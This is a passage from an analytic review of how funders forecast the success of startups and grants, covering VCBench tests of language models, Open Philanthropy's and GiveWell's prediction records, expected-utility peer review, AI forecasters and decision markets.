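Åstebro and Koehler came closest to measuring calibration. They built a statistical model of how the Canadian analysts turned their 37 ratings into a grade of C or better, and treated the model's output as the analysts' implied probability of success. These probabilities were too high and too extreme, especially for ideas with uncertain demand or a risky development process. Åstebro and Koehler attribute this to the analysts concentrating on the details of each idea and comparing it with a few similar ones from their files. The analysts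 seldom learned what had happened to past ideas and had no figures for the base rate.

This explanation is plausible, but some of the error comes from the method. The analysts gave 26% of ideas an A, B or C, while only 11% of ideas sold. A C meant the inventor could go ahead but should expect modest returns, so an analyst who gave one was not necessarily predicting a sale.

Åstebro and Koehler recommend an easy correction: look up how often past ideas with the same grade succeeded. In their data, someone using the 1989–93 figures would have given an idea graded B a 24% chance of success, a C 20% and a D 4%. The later success rates were 17%, 21% and 7%, so the old figures would have been a decent guide for those grades.

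### Language models and anonymous founders

Åstebro and Koehler cite a test in which a simple model outperformed 51 venture capitalists. The model gave equal weight to each piece of information and reached 60% accuracy, while the investors averaged between 17% and 40%. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could pick successful founders from their education and careers. It used 9,000 profiles, mostly of people who founded American companies between 2010 and 2018, with names, employers, universities and dates removed. A founder counted as successful if the company was sold or went public at a value above $500 million, or raised more than that amount.

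By this definition, 9% of the founders in the test succeeded, compared with 1.9% of founders in reality. Precision, the share of picks that succeed, depends heavily on this base rate. If a model picks a fraction t of the successes and a fraction f of the failures, its precision at base rate b is

tb / (tb + f(1 − b)).

The last column of the table uses this formula to estimate precision at the real base rate, assuming t and f stay the same.

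| Model | Founders picked | Share of successes found | Precision in the test | Precision at a 1.9% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42 | 3% | 59% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 64 | 4% | 54% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | about 450 | 16% | 29% | 7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | about 4,400 | 69% | 13% | 3% |

By the same definition, 5.6% of the companies that leading venture firms back at this stage succeed, as do 3.2% of those backed by Y Combinator, a well-known start-up programme. Chen and colleagues conclude that several models outperformed top investors, though they acknowledge that the comparison is unequal because investors can fund only companies that come to them and accept their money. But the investors' figures also include any benefit from their reputation and advice, which the models didn't have.

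The test may also have been easier than real investing. Companies counted as failures only if they had no sale, stock market listing or substantial later funding within eight years. That seems to leave out many companies with middling results, which would be the hardest to tell from great successes. The models were also trained on text written after most of these companies had succeeded or failed, so their predictions might have reflected which industries had boomed, even when they couldn't identify the founder.

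A more obvious danger is that a model may recognise the founders. In an early trial, OpenAI's o3 used web searches to identify a founder in under two minutes from a description of two previous jobs. Chen and colleagues then asked models to name 300 of the successful founders. With only the founders' names hidden, a model with web search identified 77% of them and a model without it identified 17%. After full anonymisation, those figures fell to 15% with web search and 1.3% without. When they ran the prediction test on the less anonymous profiles, o3 found 21% of the successes instead of 7%, and they suspect that recognition was the main reason.

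Even 1.3% could matter for a model that makes very few picks, since it corresponds to about 11 of the 810 successful founders and DeepSeek-V3 found only 24 successes in total. Chen and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning in one part of the data where precision was unusually high, and found no sign that the models had named anyone. That part contained several founders who had already sold or listed a company worth more than $500 million, which made them obvious picks. Newer models may be better at judging founders, but their training data is also more likely to include information about these founders.

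### What is different about judging people

Founders try to impress the people deciding whether to fund them, a problem that forecasters in a tournament don't face. Both the Nigerian and Ghanaian competitions gave applicants a course in writing business plans. The panels in Ghana also marked presenters on confidence, which a well-rehearsed founder can display whatever the state of the business. MIT's service removed much of the salesmanship by having its staff write every summary, and the Canadian analysts avoided personal contact with inventors to stay detached.

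Investors generally want to meet founders, and a conversation may reveal determination or evasiveness that a document wouldn't show. The studies of judges don't show whether meeting founders helps, because the Ghanaian judges, who met applicants, and the Canadian and MIT judges, who didn't, all had some success. A useful experiment would randomly assign some judges to interview applicants and others to read the same information on paper.

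Founders can also abandon the plan a judge has just assessed. Scott and colleagues cite research in which new companies often changed or broadened their original idea, which is a reason to bet on the founder. Jang and Kaplan cite a study of companies that went public, which supports betting on the idea because the business stayed fairly stable and the managers were more likely to change. Scott and colleagues point out that the two studies covered different industries, so both could be right. Union Square Ventures was right to like Airbnb's founders in 2009 but underestimated how far their business could go. It turned them down because it couldn't imagine air mattresses in living rooms replacing hotels.

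Venture capitalists deal with this uncertainty by paying in stages. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Funding it outright would lose $10 on average. Suppose an early test has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. After a good result, the project would be worth $890 more than it costs, so a 10% chance of getting one makes the test worth up to $89. A funder who works this way can be less accurate about founders at the start, but has to be good at revising forecasts as results come in and willing to stop paying when they are bad.

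## Funders who write down forecasts about their grants

Funders can't easily tell whether a peer reviewer's rating was wrong. If a reviewer gives a proposal a 3 on the 1–9 scale described in the Good Science Project's essay, no later result can show that the rating should have been a 5. A probability is easier to check because a funder can compare it with what happened. A few funders now collect probabilities, some to learn from grants already made and others as a possible way to choose new ones.

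### Open Philanthropy's record

Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, has published the most detailed record of such forecasts. When its staff recommend a grant, they can add predictions to the write-up, each with a probability and a deadline. One prediction gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Another gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. The person who made a prediction usually also marks it true or false, often when the grant comes up for renewal.

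Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed the 743 predictions that staff had marked true or false by March 2022.

| Stated probability | Predictions | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
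| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

The predictions were fairly well calibrated except for the near-certain ones, of which only 5 of 8 came true. This is a small sample, but if those events had really been 95% likely, the chance of three or more failures would have been less than 1%.

The average Brier score was 0.217. Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, splits it into miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty:

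0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250.

Perfect calibration would have improved the score only to 0.213. Most of the room for improvement is in resolution, which could have been as high as 0.25. A forecaster would get a resolution of 0.037 by sorting the predictions into two equal groups, with 69% coming true in one group and 31% in the other.

A grantmaker with good calibration but little resolution can plan a programme but will struggle to choose between projects. If calibrated staff give each of 100 milestones a 50% chance, the funder can expect about 50 successes and budget for the failures, but it won't know which grantees will need more help or which grants it should have declined.

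The figures in the table imply an AUC of about 0.71, not far below the 0.76 that forecasters reached on replications. The staff may have been worse than this at ranking grants, because write-ups typically contained several predictions and some milestones are obviously harder than others. Someone who gives a grantee a 90% chance of hiring one analyst and a 10% chance of hiring ten will probably be right both times, which raises the AUC without showing that this grantee is better than any other. The predictions also cover only grants that Open Philanthropy approved, so they give no information about the applicants it turned down.

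Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's internal guide to forecasting, explained the low resolution by saying that people can become well calibrated through training and reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but have to gather information about each question to get good resolution. Staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes, whereas superforecasters' scores come partly from hours of research and frequent updates. Staff may therefore have known more about their grantees than their probabilities showed. Prieto was unsure whether more time on each forecast would be worth it, given grant investigators' other work. Staff accuracy did not seem to improve over the years.

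Long-range forecasts were about as accurate as short-range ones, which is surprising because distant events are usually harder to predict. A likely reason is that staff chose their own questions and may have avoided long-range ones that seemed too hard to predict.

Prieto compared the staff's score of 0.217 with 0.21 for untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project and 0.150 for the Metaculus community. The questions were very different, and the two platforms averaged scores over time as people updated their forecasts, while the staff forecast once. The comparison is therefore too rough to show whether grantmakers are better or worse forecasters than tournament entrants.

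### Marking one's own forecasts

Since staff marked their own predictions, they could have given themselves the benefit of the doubt, even without meaning to. Suppose that in one case out of 20, someone who had given an event a 70% chance marked it true when an outsider would have marked it false. The squared error in each such case would be 0.09 instead of 0.49, which would improve the average score by 0.02. The staff's average score was only 0.033 better than that of someone who always says 50%. Nothing suggests that staff were this generous, but if they were, it would account for most of their apparent skill.

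Missing results are another problem. By March 2022, 1,345 of the 2,850 predictions had come due. Staff had not yet scored 487 of these, mainly because the grants were still active and might be renewed. They labeled another 115 "not assessed", in some cases because the wording was vague or the answer would have taken too long to find. If the unscored predictions were harder than the rest, the true score is worse than 0.217.

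Prieto also argued that good foresight does not guarantee good decisions, because an event's likelihood has nothing to do with its importance. Some staff saw little use in writing predictions so loosely connected to decisions, and Wu and Dworkin note that the forecasts did not directly influence which grants Open Philanthropy made. The forecasts may still have helped colleagues communicate, since a numerical probability is clearer than "seems likely", which could mean 55% or 90%.

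Prieto saw several obstacles to using outside forecasters as a remedy for self-marking and lack of time. These included confidentiality and the risk of annoying grantees with demands for information. The predictions were also so specific that outsiders would have little insight without background knowledge, which they would presumably have to get by talking to the grant investigators. A strong tournament record may be worth less on grants, because much of the useful information is in private conversations, whereas a superforecaster working on an election can read nearly everything the experts can.

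### What GiveWell changed

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends grants to health and anti-poverty programmes, had a similar experience. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts that its researchers made between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had results. The forecasts were somewhat too extreme, since events the researchers thought unlikely happened more often than forecast and those they thought likely happened less often. For example, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% of those events happened. GiveWell could correct this by moving its forecasts a little towards 50%. It called its overall score reasonable but did not publish a figure.

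GiveWell thought the bigger lesson was how to make forecasts useful. Some of its questions depended on analyses that it didn't carry out in time. In January 2022, when it made a grant for dispensers that treat drinking water with chlorine, it gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 it would estimate the programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. By then it did not have enough new data to update the estimate, so nobody could score the forecast. Even when GiveWell can score it, the answer will be GiveWell's own judgement. A researcher could do well on such questions by knowing how colleagues think, without being any better at predicting how many lives the dispensers save.

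The review also showed that GiveWell and the organisations it funds were often too optimistic about timelines. GiveWell responded by planning training for its researchers and a yearly review of its forecasts. It also started a staff tournament on subjects such as elections and celebrity couples. If GiveWell published each person's tournament score alongside their score on grant forecasts, the comparison would be a small but direct test of whether forecasting skill carries over.

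GiveWell also posted some of its questions on Metaculus, and Metaculus and other contributors offered $2,250 in prizes for insightful comments. The winners impressed GiveWell with kinds of information it hadn't seen before. This is more encouraging about outsiders than Prieto's view. GiveWell publishes a page about each grant, which gives outsiders more to work with, and the prizes rewarded clear reasoning.

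### Multiplying probability by value

Both of these funders mostly used forecasts to learn about grants they had decided to make. In 2021, the economists Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan proposed using forecasts to make the decision. Wu (2023), in *Risk and Reward in Peer Review*, describes their method. Reviewers name the main outcome a project could produce, and a secondary one if they can think of one. They then estimate the probability P of each outcome and its value u. The proposal's score is its expected utility,

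u₁P₁ + u₂P₂ + …

In an ordinary review, people can combine feasibility and importance however they like, and Wu argues that they tend to give feasibility too much weight. The formula fixes the weights. If a panel rates proposals from 1 to 10 for feasibility and impact and averages the ratings, three extra points for impact count the same as three extra points for feasibility. On Wu and Dworkin's impact scale, each extra point doubles the value, so going from a score of 5 to a score of 8 raises the value from 32 units to 256.

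| | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility rating | 9 | 2 |
| Impact score | 5 | 8 |
| Average of the two ratings | 7 | 5 |
| Chance of success | 90% | 20% |
| Value if it succeeds | 32 | 256 |
| Expected utility | 28.8 | 51.2 |

The panel would choose A, but B has nearly twice the expected utility. This reversal depends heavily on using a scale where each point doubles the value. If 5 and 8 were ordinary points, the expected utilities would be 4.5 for A and 1.6 for B. Franzoni and Stephan had reviewers rate value on an ordinary scale, from 0 to 100. Multiplying probability by value helps risky proposals only if reviewers can express how much more valuable those proposals would be if they succeeded.

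In this example, B remains the better choice as long as its chance of success is above about 11%, so a reviewer who estimated 12% instead of 20% would still pick the right proposal. But a reviewer who gave B an impact score of 7 instead of 8 would calculate an expected utility of 25.6 and choose A. Lowering the impact score by one point reduces expected utility as much as halving the probability. Superforecasters have shown they can estimate probabilities well, but reviewers' biggest errors may well be in estimating impact.

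Wu designed the doubling scale partly to reduce the influence of a single hostile reviewer. Most funding goes to proposals with scores near the top of the scale, where one very bad rating can lower an average more than one very good rating can raise it. Under the new method, the funder converts scores to values before averaging them. A proposal with scores of 4, 4 and 9 has an average score of 5.7, lower than a proposal with three 6s. But its average value is 181, compared with 64 for the other proposal, so it ranks higher.

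This helps proposals that divide reviewers, but it also gives one enthusiastic reviewer a lot of influence. If reviewers' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, converting scores to values inflates the average by about 70%, because overestimates add more than underestimates take away. Proposals that are harder to judge would gain the most. A funder would need to shrink the estimates, as it would to correct for the optimizer's curse, or it would favour confusing proposals over good ones.

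### The pilot by the Federation of American Scientists

The Federation of American Scientists and Metaculus tried the method in autumn 2023, and Wu reports the results in *Predicting Progress*. They used five life-science proposals for focused research organisations, temporary non-profits that each tackle one technical problem. They asked reviewers to assume that each project would receive $50 million over five years. Each proposal had two milestones, one its authors felt confident about and one more ambitious.

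The organisers recruited 20 experts to each review one proposal in their field, and received 19 complete reviews. For each milestone, the experts estimated the chance of success, the scientific impact and the social impact. As a reference point, the organisers told them that a small group of life scientists had rated the average standard NIH research grant 5.2 for scientific impact and 3.1 for social impact.

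The last column of the table shows the value the method gives for the experts' average scores, divided by the value of an average NIH grant. These figures are approximate because Wu converted each expert's scores to values before averaging.

| Proposal | Chance of first milestone | Chance of second milestone | Expected value (average NIH grant = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 41% | 8.8 |
| 2 | 88% | 36% | 5.0 |
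| 3 | 68% | 34% | 5.2 |
| 4 | 72% | 47% | 2.2 or 3.3 |
| 5 | 55% | 40% | 2.7 |

Proposal 2 was the most likely to reach its first milestone, but more than 60% of its expected value comes from the second, which the experts thought it would probably miss. A funder who looked only at the chance of early success would favor this proposal without considering the source of most of its value.

Proposal 4 has two values because its milestones were ambiguous. The first milestone was a tool to stimulate and record every neuron in the worm *C. elegans*, and the second was a model that could predict how the neurons respond. The organisers assumed that reviewers would include the tool's value when they scored the model, but some reviewers scored the model lower than the tool, which suggests that they judged it separately. Proposal 4 ranks last if the reviewers' scores for the model include the tool, and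 moves ahead of proposal 5 if they don't. Wu recommends stating that later milestones include earlier ones.

The published formula for independent milestones, which appears in both this report and the earlier paper by Wu and Dworkin, is also wrong. It subtracts the value of both milestones whenever both succeed, so complete success would have a value of zero. The correct formula is u₁P₁ + u₂P₂. Using the wrong one would reduce proposal 5's expected value by about 45%.

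A bigger puzzle is that the scores don't match the costs. The NIH grants in the comparison provide $1–2 million, so a $50 million project costs 25 to 50 times as much, but the best proposal scored only about nine times as high. Perhaps ordinary grants are better value for money, but the experts may not have been treating each point as a doubling. Someone used to rating excellent work 8 out of 10 might give an 8 without meaning that the proposal is worth eight times as much as a 5.

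Each expert saw only one proposal, so the funder would also have to assume that five groups used the scale the same way. If one group's scores were a point too high, its proposal would look twice as valuable as it should. The NIH reference point was meant to prevent this, but the scientists who supplied it disagreed by about 1.5 points, almost a factor of three in value.

### How reviewers responded

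Two-thirds of the reviewers liked the method or thought it worth pursuing, apart from complaints that the proposals were only a few pages long. Several liked having to judge separately whether a project could succeed and whether it would matter. Others felt they were guessing, partly because the proposals contained little detail about methods.

One reviewer noticed that the method gives applicants a reason to write vague milestones, since these are easier to claim as successes. For example, a team that promised to "publish promising new interactions" between viruses and bacteria could meet that milestone by publishing almost anything. The reviewer suggested splitting it into five specific steps. Wu concluded that applicants should not define their milestones alone, and that programme managers or reviewers would do it better.

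Wu makes clear that the pilot had no control group, and it also had no money to award. It showed that scientists can fill in the forms without extra help, but it could not show whether the method picks different proposals from an ordinary panel, let alone better ones.

Bento (2025), in *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, registered a field experiment with a comparison group. Three reviewers of each proposal use a funder's standard form. A fourth first lists the project's possible outcomes, giving each a value from 0 to 10 and a probability, and then fills in the standard form. Bento planned to collect 133 reviews of the new kind and 399 of the usual kind by the end of data collection in December 2025. No results appeared to be public a year later.

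The experiment should show whether the new form makes reviewers more favourable to risky projects, but it has some weaknesses. The last reviewer to join gets the new form, and people who respond late may differ from those who respond early. The expected-utility ranking will also use only one review per proposal, while the standard ranking averages three, so the two methods could fund different proposals largely because a single review is noisy. The ordinary 0–10 value scale also makes it hard to record that one project would be a hundred times as valuable as another.

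### The public tournament

Metaculus opened the pilot's questions to the public as well. It says the tournament had 30 questions and included three of its Pro Forecasters, whom it hires for their strong records. This could have been almost exactly the right test of the first transfer claim, with specialists and proven forecasters giving probabilities for the same research milestones.

The answers are years away, because the projects have until the end of 2030 to reach their milestones and a panel is supposed to judge their impact in 2032. The questions also assume that the projects received funding by 2025, so they can't be answered for any project that didn't. The organisers do not appear to have published a comparison of the experts, the professionals and the public.

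The experts gave the worm model an average chance of 47%, while 16 forecasters on Metaculus' *Model of C. elegans nervous system* gave it 25%. The question was still open in June 2026. Those 16 may include some of the experts, since the tournament combined everyone's forecasts. The difference is in the same direction as in the biology laboratory trial, where the virologists were much more optimistic than the superforecasters. But one milestone gives only a hint of how the groups differed, and a lower forecast is not necessarily more accurate.

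### How good AI forecasters are

AI models could make this kind of review much cheaper, because they can research a question for longer than a busy grant investigator would. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses, concludes that AI forecasters are better than the public and close to the combined forecast of the Metaculus community, but still worse than the best humans.

Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a contest in which 173 automated forecasters, or bots, predicted events between January and May 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. A team of ten Pro Forecasters answered 99 of the 297 questions and beat a team of the ten best bots. Pro Forecasters had also won the four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and Metaculus reported no clear sign that the bots were catching up over that period. Companies have released stronger models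 since May 2026, so the gap may now be smaller. These contests used Pro Forecasters rather than the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters, but both groups were chosen for their accuracy.

In an autumn 2025 survey of bot makers, setting a maximum and minimum on the bot's probabilities was the practice that best distinguished the stronger winners from the weaker ones. This is an easy way to avoid serious errors on ordinary questions, but it could be harmful in funding. A bot that never goes below 3% would give the same forecast to a project with a 1 in 50 chance of a breakthrough and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance, and a funder of long shots needs to tell them apart.

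### Eighteen proposals at three funding levels

In August 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch applied its AI forecaster to 18 organisations and researchers seeking donations for work on AI safety. *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* describes the exercise, which also advertises the forecaster, a tool the company sells. The forecaster estimated each project's chance of success if a donor gave nothing, part of the amount requested, or all of it. Forecasting all 54 scenarios cost $57. On average, the forecaster ran 78 searches and read 39 pages per proposal.

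The company wanted to predict impact but found it too hard to define, so it forecast uptake instead. It asked whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take a public action that required substantial resources and relied on the project's new work. It turned this question into a specific test for each project. The table shows seven of the 18 projects, with the gain in probability for each $10,000 requested.

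| Project | Request | Test | Chance with $0 | Chance with full amount | Gain per $10,000 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $1 million | 250 non-US parliamentarians back its campaign | 39% | 70% | 0.31 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | $2.47 million | One outside body uses or cites its technical work | 11% | 27% | 0.06 |
| Transluce | $1.96 million | Two AI labs or government institutes report using its tools | 21% | 31% | 0.05 |
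| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | 16% | 26% | 2.0 |
| PauseAI US | $450,000 | 10 members of Congress sign its letter | 7% | 15% | 0.18 |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | Two outside groups use or extend its methods | 46% | 49% | 0.05 |
| Tarbell Center | $171,000 | Official proceedings cite journalism it supported twice | 78% | 81% | 0.18 |

A donor who backed the projects most likely to succeed would choose the Tarbell Center, where the money barely changes the forecast. A donor who went by total gain would choose ControlAI, and one who went by gain per dollar would choose AI Safety Camp. FutureSearch warned readers not to treat its table as a ranking of merit, because the projects' outcomes are not equally valuable.

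### The trouble with proxy outcomes

Uptake is a proxy for impact, and the two can differ. Parliamentarians might sign a statement and then vote the other way. A technical idea that nobody uses until 2032 would count as a failure, even if it turned out to be the most important of the 18. FutureSearch left out some projects, including a community space and a talk show, because its test did not suit them. A funder that relied on such tests would gradually shift its money towards work that produces visible endorsements early.

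The difficulty of each test also affects the forecasts. ControlAI started with about 120 to 130 qualifying parliamentarians and needed roughly four more a month to reach 250. Reaching 249 counts as a complete failure. A target of 200 would have had a much higher probability for the same work and impact. The gap between ControlAI's 39% and PauseAI's 7% therefore reflects the company's choice of targets as much as it reflects the two campaigns.

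Proxies become less reliable once people know that money depends on them. ControlAI's staff could spend their time collecting easy signatures instead of persuading the politicians who matter. Prieto had the same worry about grant investigators who choose and mark their own predictions. FutureSearch adds that its forecaster pays less attention to red flags that hardly change the probability. For example, an organisation with serious management problems could still get its 250 signatures. FutureSearch advises donors to investigate further before giving.

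### Estimating what the money changes

Forecasting at several funding levels is an attempt to measure the "but for" effect that Wu and Dworkin described. The $0 forecast assumes that this donor gives nothing, but the project may still get money because the forecast accounts for what other donors would then do. The difference between the forecasts is the estimated effect of the donor's decision.

Asking how well a project would do "if it is fully funded" can give a misleading answer. Suppose half of all applicants are strong, with a 60% chance of success, and half are weak, with a 20% chance. Suppose also that funding doesn't change either group's chances. If donors fully fund 80% of the strong applicants and 20% of the weak ones, 52% of the fully funded projects will succeed, compared with 28% of the others. The 24-point difference comes entirely from which applicants the donors chose. FutureSearch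 therefore tells its forecaster to treat the funding as the donor's own decision, not as evidence that the applicant is strong.

The partial amounts can help a donor decide how much to give. The first $250,000 for ControlAI raises its chance from 39% to 54%, and the next $750,000 raises it to 70%. The first payment raises the chance almost three times as much per dollar as the second, so a donor with limited money might prefer to give part of the request and spend the rest elsewhere.

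These differences depend on the accuracy of the forecasts behind them. FutureSearch gave Claude Code, a general AI agent, the same instructions and background for three of the proposals. The two systems' forecasts for Transluce without a donation were close, at 25% and 21%. For ControlAI, Claude gave 55% and FutureSearch 39%. For the GPAI Policy Lab, the figures were 28% and 11%. That 17-point gap is slightly larger than the 16 points by which FutureSearch expected full funding to help.

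Claude accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters and described an evaluation of the campaign as independent, although its authors overlapped with ControlAI's staff. FutureSearch missed that the GPAI Policy Lab's chief executive sits on a scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI law. Neither system contacted the applicants. FutureSearch says it is confident in its forecasts because its tool has outperformed leading general agents on thousands of other questions. People make the same inference about superforecasters, and in both cases a funder needs evidence that the skill carries over to grants before relying on it.

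The results at the end of 2028 will provide only a little of that evidence. Each project will have received one amount of money, so nobody will see how it would have done with more or less. The forecasts add up to about 5.9 successes if the donor gives nothing and 8.5 if every project gets its full request. Even if the projects' results are independent, luck alone would typically move the total by about 1.8, so the number of successes could easily fit either set of forecasts. To learn whether the estimated gains were real, a funder would have to choose at random among many similar applicants, as the organisers of YouWiN! did, and also follow those it turned down.

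## Markets that decide which projects get money

In a decision market, forecasts expressed as prices determine who gets money. Open Philanthropy, GiveWell and the Federation of American Scientists all collected forecasts but did not use them this way. The economist Robin Hanson, who had earlier suggested betting on scientific claims, proposed decision markets in 1999 and later called their use in government "futarchy". They would let a funder benefit from good forecasters without having to find them, since anyone with information the price doesn't reflect can profit by trading on it. But when prices determine the choice, traders can gain by misleading the funder, and even if they trade honestly, the price may not show what a grant would achieve.

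### From prices to a choice

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes a procedure in which the organiser opens a separate market for each option. Traders bet on how well that option would turn out, for example whether a project would meet its milestone. When trading ends, the organiser chooses an option by applying a rule, announced in advance, to the final prices. The simplest rule is to take the option with the highest price. In the basic version, the organiser cancels all bets on the other options and returns the money. Traders who bet on the chosen option get paid once its result is known.

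Cancelling bets gives traders a reason to lie. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers, A or B, is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. One trader agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the trader honestly raises A's price to 70%, the manager still hires B, so the trader's bet on A is cancelled and earns nothing.

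The trader can make more money by selling B until its price falls below 70%. The manager then hires A, the worse developer. The bet on A counts, and the organiser cancels the misleading bets on B, so the trader loses no money on them.

Traders also have little reason to study proposals that are unlikely to win, although a funder would especially like to hear about overlooked good ones. Suppose a funder will support 10 of 100 proposals, and a trader realises that the one ranked 70th by price is heavily underpriced. The trader earns nothing from this unless the price rises into the top ten.

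### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues solve both problems by leaving part of the choice to chance. Every option must have some probability of being chosen, and the organiser divides traders' gains and losses on the chosen option by the probability it had.

Suppose the market uses the same pricing formula as the replication markets, with b = 100. A trader who believes the true probability is q, and moves the price from p₀ to p₁, expects to gain

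100 × [q × ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))]

tokens if the bet counts. In the hiring example, raising A from 60% to 70% is worth 2.2 tokens to the trader, while pushing B from 80% down to 69% has an expected cost of 3.1. The table compares the original rule with one where the manager hires the developer with the higher price only 90% of the time.

| Trader's strategy | Higher price always wins | Higher price wins 90% of the time, with scaled payoffs |
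|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0 | +2.2 |
| Also push B down to 69% | +2.2 | −0.9 |

Under the second rule, the honest bet on A counts only 10% of the time, but the organiser multiplies the result by ten, so its expected value is still 0.1 × 10 × 2.2 = 2.2 tokens. Lying about B now carries its full expected loss, because the manager will sometimes hire B anyway, and the trader will then lose ten times as much.

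Chen and colleagues proved that no payment scheme can make honest reporting the best strategy for every trader if an option has no chance of being chosen. Suppose two traders disagree only about that option. Nobody will ever see how it turns out, so the organiser can't base their payments on who was right.

The less likely an option is to be selected, the more the organiser can lose. In a market that opens at 50% with b = 100, the organiser can lose at most 69 tokens to the traders. If the option has only a 1% chance of selection, the maximum loss rises to about 6,900. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) adds that the organiser must sometimes carry out an option that it expects to be worse. The paper proposes having traders forecast a proxy instead, so that the organiser can choose the best option. Presumably this works only if the organiser can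 observe the proxy for every option, including those it rejects.

A research funder might lose little by using the lottery. In the earlier selection model, with s = 2 and r = 0.3, a funder with ten grants for 100 proposals would lose only about 4% of the total value of its grants if it awarded nine by score and drew the tenth at random from the other 91. The funder could also learn from the lottery winners how low-rated proposals turn out, which most studies of peer review couldn't observe.

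Traders might like it less. Each of the 91 proposals would have a 1.1% chance of winning the draw, so traders' gains and losses would be 91 times as large. Wang and Pfeiffer have traders pay in full for their shares and get nothing back if the option isn't chosen, so that nobody ends up owing money. Someone who bought shares in one of the 91 proposals would then lose the whole stake about 99% of the time. Most people would find such a bet unattractive, but the theory assumes that they care only about their average winnings.

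Chen and colleagues also assume that traders don't care which option wins, but grant applicants do. An applicant for a $100,000 grant could lose thousands of dollars pushing up the price of their own project and still come out ahead.

### When a price is not an effect

A conditional price can mislead a funder even if every trader is honest. It estimates how well a project will do in the cases where the funder chooses it, and those cases may be unusual. The blogger Dynomight made this objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), using the example of Tesla's board deciding whether to fire Elon Musk. The board could compare bets on the share price if it fires Musk with bets on the price if it doesn't. But if the board would fire Musk only after a scandal, the predicted price if it fires him would include the damage from the scandal as well as the effect of the firing.

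Bolton Bailey turned one of Dynomight's thought experiments into a real market on Manifold. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* also recounts the dispute. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands on the same side, with a 59% chance that the side is heads. A day before trading closed, everyone would learn which side it was. After trading closed, the organiser would flip the coin with the higher closing price, pay $1 per contract on it if it landed heads, and cancel bets on the other coin.

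At the start, A was slightly more likely to land heads, but traders rightly bid B's price far above A's. If B turned out to be a heads coin, its price would rise to nearly $1, the organiser would flip it, and its buyers would win. If it turned out to be a tails coin, its price would collapse, the organiser would flip A, and B's buyers would get their money back. B's buyers could hardly lose, so a contract on B was worth almost $1 even though B had only a 59% chance of landing heads.

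This bias disappeared before the market closed, because by then everyone knew coin B's type. Dynomight therefore proposed a version where the bias could last until the end. Each day, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends trading, a 2 reveals coin B's type, and any other number changes nothing. Trading is as likely to end before the reveal as after it. If it ends before, the organiser flips B, which has the higher price. If the reveal comes first, the organiser flips B only if it is a heads coin. Overall, the organiser flips B in 79.5% of runs and gets heads from it in 59% of all runs, so a contract on B is worth 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents. Someone who chose B because of that price would still have only a 59% chance of heads.

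In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that both examples produce biased prices and that those prices shouldn't be taken at face value. He calls the problem "decision selection bias" and says it arises when the decision depends on information that comes out after traders set prices. He recommends announcing the decision's timing just before making it and letting people with the decision-maker's information trade. If the timing is uncertain, the organiser can run a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options.

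Hanson and Dynomight therefore mostly disagree about how easy the problem is to avoid. A funder could easily create the problem by checking references after the market closes. Suppose a project has a 30% chance of success. Half the time, its references will be good, its chance will rise to 50%, and the funder will fund it. Otherwise, its chance will fall to 10% and the funder will decline. Traders should price the project at 50%, its chance of success if funded, which is above the price of a rival whose chance is known to be 40%. If the funder relied on those prices and skipped the check, it would choose the worse project. The bias favours projects that the funder is about to learn a lot about, just as it favoured the trick coin.

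Hanson would advise finishing the checks first. A later critique, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, disputes his broader remedy of giving the market as much control over the decision as possible. It credits Caspar Oesterheld with noticing in 2017 that futarchy follows evidential decision theory. Under that theory, people should choose the option they would be most pleased to learn they had chosen, which isn't always the one with the best effects.

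Random selection with scaled payoffs also removes the bias. If the organiser sometimes flipped coin B even after everyone knew it was a tails coin, its buyers would take large losses in those cases. On average, a buyer who paid p would then have a 59% chance of gaining 1 − p and a 41% chance of losing p, so the fair price would be 59 cents.

### Choosing which studies to repeat

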